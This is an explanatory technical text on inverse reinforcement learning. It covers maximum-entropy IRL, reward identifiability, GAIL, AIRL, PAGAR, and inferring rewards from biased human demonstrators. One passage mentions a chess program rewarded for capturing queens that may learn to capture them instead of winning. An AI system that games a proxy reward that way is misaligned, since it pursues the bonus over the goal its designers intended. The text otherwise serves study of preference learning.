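Many different policies can have the same feature totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose among them using a principle from statistics. They pick the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the data, because any other would add a preference that the data don't support. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ P log P.

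They apply this to whole paths. Let P(ζ) be the probability of path ζ, let f(ζ) be its feature counts, and let f̃ be the average counts in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to two conditions: the model's average counts Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) equal f̃, and the probabilities add up to 1. The standard technique gives each condition a multiplier, θ for the feature counts and c for the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

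−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + c = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. The multipliers θ now act as reward weights, and θ·f(ζ) is the reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

To fit the weights, a program maximises the probability of the demonstrated paths. The slope of the log-probability with respect to θ is the demonstrators' average feature counts minus the model's. If drivers average three left turns per trip and the model's paths average five, the program lowers the weight on left turns. It stops when the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. When each action always leads to the same outcome, the log-probability has a single peak, so the program can't get stuck at an inferior solution. It also doesn't have to list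 every path, since it can add up their contributions by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start.

The zero reward no longer explains every behavior. It now makes every path equally likely, so seeing a rabbit take the same one of two equally short routes ten times in a row is strong evidence against it. This advantage depends on an assumption about how demonstrators choose.

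### Two routes and then a third

Suppose drivers make 100 trips between the same two places. They take a 10-minute route on 73 trips and a 12-minute route on the other 27. If minutes are the only feature, the faster route is exp(2w) times as likely as the slower one, where w is the penalty per minute. The log-odds are log(73/27), or about 1, so 2w ≈ 1 and w ≈ 0.5 per minute.

Then a 14-minute route opens. Relative to the 10-minute route, the three routes have weights of 1, exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−2) = 0.14, which add up to 1.50. Dividing each weight by that total gives predicted shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

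The role of entropy is easier to see with three routes. The predicted shares give an average trip of 10.85 minutes. The average would be the same if 79% of drivers took the fastest route, 21% took the slowest, and none took the 12-minute route. The maximum-entropy principle rules out this split, which matching the average alone can't do, because the average gives no evidence that drivers avoid the 12-minute route.

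A clone trained on the original 100 trips can't make the prediction. It learns a probability of 73% for the first route and 27% for the second, which leaves none for any other route, and neither probability is linked to travel time. The training data would look the same if drivers preferred the first route because it passes a good bakery.

An engineer could build a clone that scores each route by its travel time and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. For a single choice this is the same model, so it would predict the same three shares. The prediction assumes that drivers care about minutes and give each minute the same weight on every route. The two methods differ when drivers make a series of choices. A clone that steers through a city has to learn how often drivers turn left at each junction for each possible destination, while inverse reinforcement learning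 can use one weight per minute for all of them.

The predicted shares are rough. With 100 trips, the 95% range for the weight is about 0.28 to 0.72 per minute, which puts the new route's share anywhere from 17% down to 4%. The formula keeps the ratio between the first two routes at 73 to 27, no matter which other routes open. But if the 14-minute route is just the 12-minute route with a detour round one block, it will probably take most of its traffic from the 12-minute route and little from the other.

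### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. For each test trip, they gave the model the start and destination and had it predict the route.

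The model had 22 features, covering types of road, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn. It learned one set of penalties for all drivers and destinations, including 1.4 seconds for each new road segment, which discourages routes made of many short streets.

One rival to the maximum-entropy model assumed that drivers are Boltzmann-rational: at each junction, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and then continuing as well as possible. β measures how reliably the driver picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. This resembles the maximum-entropy rule, but it compares actions at one junction instead of whole paths. Suppose that three equally good paths lead to a destination, and two of them share their first turn. The maximum-entropy model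 gives each path a probability of one third. The junction-by-junction model splits the traffic in half at the first turn, then splits the traffic on the shared turn in half again, so the paths get 50%, 25% and 25%.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
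| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the Boltzmann-rational model was statistically significant but only one to two percentage points on these measures. The difference in probabilities was larger, with the maximum-entropy model assigning the drivers' actual paths about 2.9 times as much probability on a geometric average. Both models did much better than the fastest-route rule, so the drivers' choices evidently reflected more than time. The best model still got nearly half of the trips substantially wrong.

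The model can also predict where a driver is going, because it captures what a sensible route to each destination looks like. If a car is heading west, eastern destinations become unlikely, since driving west is a poor way to start a trip east. Ziebart and colleagues used the first part of a trip to predict which of five destinations the driver was heading for.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

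The weight of 0.5 per minute is ambiguous because the data determine only the product of β and the penalty per minute in the Boltzmann formula. Drivers who care a lot about time but choose carelessly would produce the same 73–27 split as drivers who care less but choose carefully. If β is unknown, multiplying every reward by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

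Potential shaping is another change that leaves behaviour alone. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, with zero for situations that end the run, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, after discounting, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s). This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the path began. The total reward of every path from the same starting point changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

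The rabbit goes from A to B to the carrot in D, where its run ends. If Φ is 10 for B and zero elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, the reward for moving from A to B rises from 0 to 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the reward for moving from B to the carrot falls from 10 to 0. The return is still 9, but the whole reward now seems to come from reaching B. The rabbit gains nothing by going back and forth between A and B, because moving back to A gives a reward of −10, which is discounted to −9 and cancels the 9 it gained.

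Ordinary bonuses lack this protection. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the example of a chess program that earns 1 for winning and 0.5 for capturing a queen. The program may learn to capture queens instead of winning. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, potential shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe in every environment, whatever the original reward.

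In a single known environment, even more rewards fit. Cao and colleagues describe all of them for a demonstrator who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which means that it varies its actions when little is at stake. They prove that for any function v you like, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

leads to exactly the observed policy π, and that no other rewards do. The formula is λ log π plus a shaping term averaged over where the action leads. With four squares and four actions, the rabbit's reward has 16 unknown numbers. Its policy supplies 12, since the probabilities in each square must add up to 1, and the other four are free.

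Setting v to zero leaves the reward λ log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the demonstrator took more often in state s. This reward fits the demonstrator's behavior perfectly, but it contains no more information than a policy cloned from that behavior.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under different rules of choice, even with unlimited data:

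| How the demonstrator chooses | Rewards that give the same behaviour |
|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | Any reward with the same best actions everywhere, including all rescaled and shaped versions |
| Boltzmann-rational with a known β | Shaped versions, and versions that redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes |

An imperfect demonstrator can therefore reveal more than a perfect one. If all 100 drivers had taken the 10-minute route, an observer would learn that drivers dislike longer trips, but not how much. The 27 slower trips let the observer estimate how much drivers dislike each extra minute, provided those trips happen for the reason the formula assumes. When people err in other ways, the ambiguity about what they want gets worse.

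If the learner will act in the same environment as the demonstrator, any reward that fits the demonstrations will do, because all such rewards recommend the same behaviour. The choice of reward matters when something in the environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that people's decision rules shift when policy does, so a pattern found under the old policy is a poor guide to behaviour under the new one. Predicting the shift requires knowing what people want.

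Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes can leave the best choice unchanged in one environment but reverse it in another. Suppose an agent that tries to walk onto a patch of sand succeeds with probability 0.8. The attempt is worth 8 on average if the reward is 10 for arriving and 0 for failing, and also if it is 0 for arriving and 40 for failing. If the agent could get 5 by sitting still, it would walk in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell whether it hoped to arrive or to fail. If a firm path is then laid so that the walk always succeeds, walking is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, so the agent should walk under the first but sit still under the second.

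Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If an action's transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, then for any value we choose, some reward gives the action that value in the new environment and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The theorem relies on letting the reward depend on an action's outcome. If the reward can depend only on the situation and the action, redistribution is impossible, although the free function v remains.

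### Watching in a second environment

The sand example also suggests the remedy, which is to watch the same agent after someone has laid the path. If the agent still walks, its goal was to reach the destination.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough. Each environment leaves one function free, v in the first and ṽ in the second, but both must give the same reward for every situation and action. For the rabbit, this means 16 equations in 8 unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails when shaping the same reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives identical results.

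Observing people with a different discount factor, meaning more or less patience for future rewards, can serve in place of observing them in a different environment. Someone who runs every morning may enjoy running or may want to be fit next year. A less patient person with the same tastes would keep running if they enjoyed it, but might stop if they ran for fitness. The learner has to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads, and varying either the consequences or the patience helps it do so.

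Several other results reduce what the observer needs:

- *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to several demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments.
- *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently varied environments make a learned reward safe to transfer even when they don't identify it fully. It also reports that a known policy with an expected reward of zero in every situation would fix the reward exactly.
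- A deadline can help within one environment. Cao and colleagues show that, if the reward stays the same over time and the demonstrator can reach enough situations in enough ways, changes in behaviour as time runs out can identify the reward.

All this is harder in practice than in theory. Two people rarely have exactly the same reward, and few observers can change someone's environment to see what they do next. If the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. It may be simpler to ask people what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that telling a machine to make coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches.

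### GAIL: a classifier in place of a reward

Early IRL methods were slow because they solved a full reinforcement-learning problem every time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon asked whether researchers needed the reward at all, since many used it only to produce a policy and then threw it away.

They consider how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action, with later visits discounted. They prove that if one runs maximum-entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, then trains a policy on the inferred reward, that policy visits each pair exactly as often as the demonstrator's does. Since no two policies have the same pattern of visits, the trained policy must be the same as the demonstrator's. A learner could therefore get the same result by matching the visits directly, without inferring a reward.

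An exact match to a finite set of recordings would be a bad idea. In a large environment, most pairs never appear in the recordings, and the learner would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon use a more forgiving comparison, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, repeats three steps:

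1. Run the learner's current policy and record the situations and actions.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrator.
3. Use reinforcement learning to change the policy a little, treating log D(s, a) as a cost.

Suppose the learner visits one state-action pair three times as often as the demonstrator. A well-trained classifier gives this pair D = 0.75, for a cost of −0.29. If the learner visits another pair only a third as often as the demonstrator, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. The learner tries to minimise its cost, so it visits the first pair less and the second more. When it visits every pair as often as the demonstrator does, D is 0.5 everywhere and changing its behaviour would no longer lower the cost.

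Like DAgger, GAIL trains on the situations the learner reaches, but nobody has to label them. If the policy drifts from the demonstrator's path, it produces unfamiliar situations that the classifier can identify as the learner's, and the high penalty pushes the policy back. In simulated physical-control tasks, Ho and Ermon found that GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin. Unlike cloning, which needs only the recordings, GAIL also needs an environment in which the learner can practise.

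GAIL also ends up with no usable reward. The classifier's score depends on the current learner, and by the end of training it is the same for every state and action. If the environment then changed, there would be no reward for retraining the policy.

### AIRL: getting the reward back

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the contest but restrict the form of the classifier. In their method, AIRL, the classifier must calculate its answer as

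D(s, a) = π(a | s) / (exp(r(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π is the learner's current policy, which the program already knows, and r is a neural network that training adjusts. The classifier can improve only by improving r.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is still 0.5. This is possible only if exp(r(s, a)) equals π(a | s), so r(s, a) equals log π(a | s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. Unlike GAIL's final score, r varies from action to action, and a new learner could train on it.

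Cao and colleagues' formula also gives this reward when v is zero and λ is 1. It rewards only copying, so it would still favour going east from A even if someone rearranged the rabbit's maze so that this move led to the hazard.

Fu and colleagues therefore split the network into two parts that match the formula for shaping:

r(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part g can depend only on the situation, and h absorbs the shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h. In the rearranged maze, g still marks C as a bad place to be, and a learner trained on it would find another route. In experiments, AIRL learned rewards that worked even after large changes to the environment, and it did much better than earlier methods in those changed environments.

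The split also assumes that the demonstrator's reward depends on the situation it is in and not on what it does. That may be reasonable for a rabbit and a carrot, but less so for a driver who dislikes left turns, unless the description of the situation includes the turn just made. Even when the assumption holds, the reward can be identified only if the environment meets further conditions, which Cao and colleagues set out.

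### Fitting the demonstrations and missing the task

A learner may not need the demonstrator's exact reward to do a job acceptably. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) therefore defines a task by the set of policies that count as acceptable, and calls a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. The reward that best fits the demonstrations may not be task-aligned. The paper proves that, with only a few demonstrations, the policy that is best under the inferred reward can do very badly under the demonstrator's own reward.

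Standard IRL picks one reward and trains a policy to maximise it, so any flaw in that reward carries over to the policy. *Offline Inverse RL* describes earlier proposals to keep the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Zhou and Li keep a looser set, which includes rewards under which the demonstrator does well but not optimally. They then look for a policy that does reasonably well under every reward in the set.

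PAGAR trains a main policy, which the engineer wants to use, and a rival policy, which stands in for the best achievable performance. The program searches the set of candidate rewards for the one under which the main policy falls furthest behind the rival, trains both policies, and repeats.

Suppose there are two candidate rewards and three policies. Policy X scores 10 under the first reward and 2 under the second, Y scores 2 and 10, and Z scores 8 under both. Ordinary IRL would choose X or Y, depending on which reward fitted slightly better, and would score 8 points below the best policy if that reward was the wrong one. PAGAR would choose Z, which is 2 points below the best policy under either reward.

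Zhou and Li tested this in small grid mazes where the layout changed on every run and the learner could see only a patch in front of it. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR reached high scores after less practice than GAIL and a variant of GAIL. They also trained learners in harder mazes using only ten demonstrations from an easier kind, and PAGAR again did best. On simulated walking and running tasks, the benefits were mixed. When they added PAGAR to an existing method that learns without practice in the environment, the average score rose from 81 to 93 on one task but didn't change on another.

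PAGAR's guarantees assume that the set of candidate rewards contains a task-aligned one. The engineer has to tune how wide the set is. If it is too narrow, the method becomes ordinary IRL. If it is too wide, it includes rewards that have little to do with the task, and no policy can do well under all of them.

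## When demonstrators make mistakes

PAGAR, like most of the methods before it, relies on demonstrators who do the task fairly well. But people make several kinds of mistakes, and some harm a learner much more than others.

A slip is a random error, such as missing a familiar turn. A clone normally copies slips, but an engineer can prevent this by making it always take the most probable action. If nine in ten rabbits go east from A and one stumbles north, this clone always goes east and does better than the average rabbit. Inverse reinforcement learning also copes with slips, because it usually models the demonstrator's choices as partly random.

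A systematic bias leads people to make the same kind of error repeatedly. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger writes 52 − 38 = 26. If most of the recorded pupils do this, the most probable answer is wrong, and more recordings only increase the clone's confidence in it. Inverse reinforcement learning tends to interpret a bias as a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program with no model of temptation would infer that this person likes smoking.

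A false belief can make a sensible choice look strange. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed takes a long detour. A policy trained to imitate the driver copies the detour, and inverse reinforcement learning may infer that the driver dislikes bridges.

Differences in skill among demonstrators cause a less obvious problem. Suppose half of a group of drivers never take a wrong turn, and the rest take one at a fifth of junctions on average. A clone that sees only the current junction learns the group's average of one wrong turn in ten, which matches none of the drivers. On trips with ten junctions, the drivers make no wrong turns 55% of the time, but the clone makes none only 35% of the time. A language model has more information, because the text so far shows how careful the writer is, but it may therefore continue a careless solution carelessly. Inverse reinforcement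 learning has a similar difficulty if it fits one level of reliability to everyone.

### Systems meant to predict mistakes

Some systems are meant to copy mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) wanted a chess program that would choose the move a human player would choose in each position. Programmers can weaken a strong chess program to human level, but the researchers saw no particular reason why this should make it play like a person. A weakened program might lose as often as a club player but blunder in positions that club players find easy.

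The chess program Maia is a modified version of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Maia learned from recorded human games instead. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, it predicted people's moves more accurately than existing chess engines did. To account for differences in skill, the researchers trained nine versions, each on games by players within a narrow range of ratings. *Maia-2* (2024) covers the different skill levels with a single model.

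*Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025) applies the same idea to psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of over 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did.

Binz and colleagues took this match in behaviour as a sign that the model and the human mind work in similar ways, and they proposed Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to this interpretation. The worry is reasonable, because different procedures can produce the same choices, just as a person can work out 5 + 7 by remembering the answer or by counting. Centaur's accuracy is good evidence that it has learned which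 errors people make, but much weaker evidence that it makes them for the same reasons.

A system meant to help people also has to do more than predict their behavior. A model could correctly predict every time the smoker will smoke and still not capture the smoker's wish to quit.

### Treating mistakes as noise

Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows for mistakes by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Serious errors are therefore rarer than minor ones. With β = 1, an action 1 point worse than the best is 2.7 times less likely to be chosen, and one 5 points worse is 148 times less likely. This is often realistic, since people take more care when more is at stake. But the rule assumes that people judge correctly what each action is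 worth and err only through random noise, so it doesn't account for the mistakes of a driver who is careful but misinformed.

In the earlier route data, 73 of 100 drivers took a 10-minute route and 27 took a 12-minute one, which gave a penalty of about 0.5 per minute. Suppose that 20 of those 27 took the slower route because they wrongly believed it was faster. They were trying to save time, so their trips aren't evidence that they were indifferent to it. If everyone with the false belief acted on it, the other 80 drivers didn't share it, and they split 73 to 7. Their log-odds of taking the faster route are log(73/7), or about 2.34, so the penalty is about 1.17 per minute. The drivers care more than twice as much about time as the original estimate implied.

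If time is all that matters, the error may do no harm, since both penalties favour the quickest route. It becomes a problem when a program has to weigh time against something else. Suppose the program has correctly learned a penalty of 1 for each pound spent, and must decide whether to pay a £1 toll to save a minute and a half. Using its learned penalty of 0.5 per minute, it values the time at 75p and refuses, but it should have paid, because at 1.17 per minute the time is worth about £1.76.

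The program would also make bad predictions. If the city put up a sign with the correct travel times, the 20 misinformed drivers would learn the truth, and the faster route's share would rise to about 91%. The Boltzmann model with a penalty of 0.5 would predict no change, because the travel times themselves haven't changed.

When enough people share a false belief, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose 60 of the 100 drivers are misinformed, and the other 40 split in the same proportion as before. About 64 drivers then take the slower route, and the estimated "penalty" becomes a bonus of about 0.3 per minute. The program would infer that people like spending time in traffic, and recording more trips would increase its confidence in that estimate without correcting the error.

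### The planner and the reward

Anyone who knew about the false belief could correct the estimate. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can't reveal which choices are mistakes. They give the observer every advantage, including perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation. Their argument goes like this:

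1. A person has a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees only the behaviour.
2. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. To prove this, take a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones. Let the complexity of a planner-reward pair be the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs add only a few lines to a description of the behaviour, which puts them among the simplest pairs that fit.
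4. Simplicity doesn't separate a goal from its opposite. If one reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is unchanged and the description is barely longer.
5. The pair that people would accept as correct is more complex than the absurd ones, because it also specifies which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

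An observer who prefers the simplest pair will therefore tend to reject the correct one.

The rabbit that walks from A to B to the carrot in D illustrates the absurd pairs. The rabbit may want nothing and have a planner that always outputs this walk. It may get a point for each move it actually makes and plan only one move ahead. Or it may lose a point for each of those moves and always pick the move with the lowest reward. By the fourth step of the argument, it could also hate carrots, want to reach the hazard, and be as bad as possible at getting what it wants.

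Watching the rabbit in a second maze would not show whether it likes carrots, because a rabbit that hates carrots and always does the opposite of what it should will also walk towards them in every maze. The earlier proof that two environments can identify a reward assumes that the planner is known.

The second of these steps has a one-line proof, but the third and fourth depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language that describes the correct pair in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward, take little code. They also show that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity doesn't remove the problem.

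The fifth step is a conjecture, supported by examples. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

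The argument is still damaging without the fifth step. Even if the correct pair were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple, so simplicity would give hardly any reason to prefer what a person wants over the exact opposite. The practical risk is also high, because any reward fits the behaviour. Whatever a machine does, its shortfall under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible.

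### What an observer has to assume

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One example is "People are usually trying to get what they want", which rules out the rabbit that wants the hazard. The hope is that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

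Evidence about how a person decided can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and think, based on his confident play, that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. A record of her reasoning could show which goal she has, because she would be reasoning from the cards in the first case and from Bob's confidence in the second.

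Even then, an observer must assume that the parts of the record mean what they appear to mean. Asking Alice what she wants requires the same assumption, because speech is a kind of behaviour and so falls under the theorem. People's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. Still, the assumption that people mostly mean what they say is modest, and it makes a great deal of evidence usable.

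Evans and colleagues designed their program to allow for human failings, specifically false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when day 30 comes. Discounting by a constant factor γ each day never produces this reversal.

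In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and eats there. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to another branch of the shop nearer her starting point. The program infers that she preferred the café and gave in to temptation, unless her choices were very noisy. In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three, yet the program gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Without a model of temptation, it infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

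Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of behaviour like Alice's, after showing them earlier trips on which she had gone to the café. The explanations people preferred also involved temptation. The program evidently uses some of the assumptions people make about each other, although this doesn't prove that those assumptions are right.

### Learning the biases from data

A programmer can't list every human failing in advance, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's planning process from examples. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A noisy-rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A program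 with the wrong theory of bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and act to make them do it again.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. One was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version of their method, the program was also given the person's rewards on some tasks, and it learned the planner from those before inferring rewards on the others. In another, it was given no rewards and started with a planner trained to imitate perfect choices, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

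They tested both on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grid mazes, using 8,000 demonstrations. The demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and easily tempted ones, with and without random noise. The scores below give the reward obtained by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average over all demonstrators | Perfect demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
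|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes perfect choices | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Neural planner learned with some known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Neural planner learned without known rewards | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choices | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner gave the best average scores. But the exact planner scored between 96 and 99 on most of the demonstrators without random noise, including biased ones, because it calculates plans exactly while a neural network only approximates them. Shah and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost by approximating outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and that the idea would need a better neural planner to be practical. When the program knew no rewards and didn't start from near-perfect choices, it learned almost nothing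 from the data and its average score fell to 2.6, much as the theorem would suggest.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) avoids the problem by setting an easier task. Its system starts with a short list of possible goals and labelled demonstrations for each. It trains one imitator per goal, then finds the imitator that best matches a new, unfinished path. Suppose someone could be walking to a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east, and always goes to the grocery through a park to the north. If they set off east, a system that expects shortest paths can't distinguish between the two goals, but one that has learned the habit predicts the workplace.

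One test used a small grid maze with demonstrators that made pointless turns. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the version that used behavioural cloning reached an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect recognition. A rival system that learned its policies by reinforcement learning scored 0.57. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, the rival scored slightly higher, 0.83 to 0.80. Much of the accuracy depends on the labels, since someone has already told the system what each demonstrator wanted.

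### When mistakes are informative

The route data have already shown that imperfect choices can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this effect across many kinds of bias. They began with the equation that a perfect planner uses to value a situation,

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

and changed one part of it at a time:

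| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A soft average replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem even more likely |
| Optimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are |
| Short-sightedness | γ is smaller, or planning stops after a few steps |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains |

They then simulated people with each type of bias and had a program infer their rewards using an exact model of that bias. In random environments with ten situations and two actions, every type except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that, given enough data, made rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did, and optimism helped the most.

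In a driving simulation, a car has to merge into traffic, and a program must work out which of four reward functions its driver has. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead behave in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about which one they have. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead swerve off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed and otherwise merge normally, so their mistakes reveal more about what they want.

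The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' program assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess. A rough model was often enough to avoid this. Modelling someone as short-sighted, without knowing how short-sighted, usually gave better estimates than assuming Boltzmann rationality. These results all come from simulations, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the estimates against it.

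### How wrong can the model be?

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning is useful only if small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the reward. When actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data.

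They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ is the list of numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ is the estimate, then under certain conditions

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, averaged over the situations the person reaches. Halving D halves the bound. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if an option becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as that reward keeps rising. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, but the biases in their experiments behaved as the bound predicts.

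Hong and colleagues had ten real people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer where the pad was from how they played. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned the players' behaviour, then mixed the clone with a near-perfect player to produce a series of increasingly realistic models of people. The more realistic the model, the better the program located the pad. This result is encouraging, but the program had only one unknown number to infer, and human goals usually involve many more.

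Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model leave the conclusions intact. If a program assumes perfect choices, any error can change its conclusions. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best actions correctly as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. The route data fit this result. The program got the direction of the preference right with 20 misinformed drivers, when the fastest route was still the most popular, but got it wrong with 60, when that route was no longer the most popular.

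The Boltzmann model can rank every policy correctly, not just identify the best one, even if its β is wrong, but only if it is right about everything else. No standard model can guarantee that it will identify even the best actions if it is wrong about the person's discount factor or about where actions lead.

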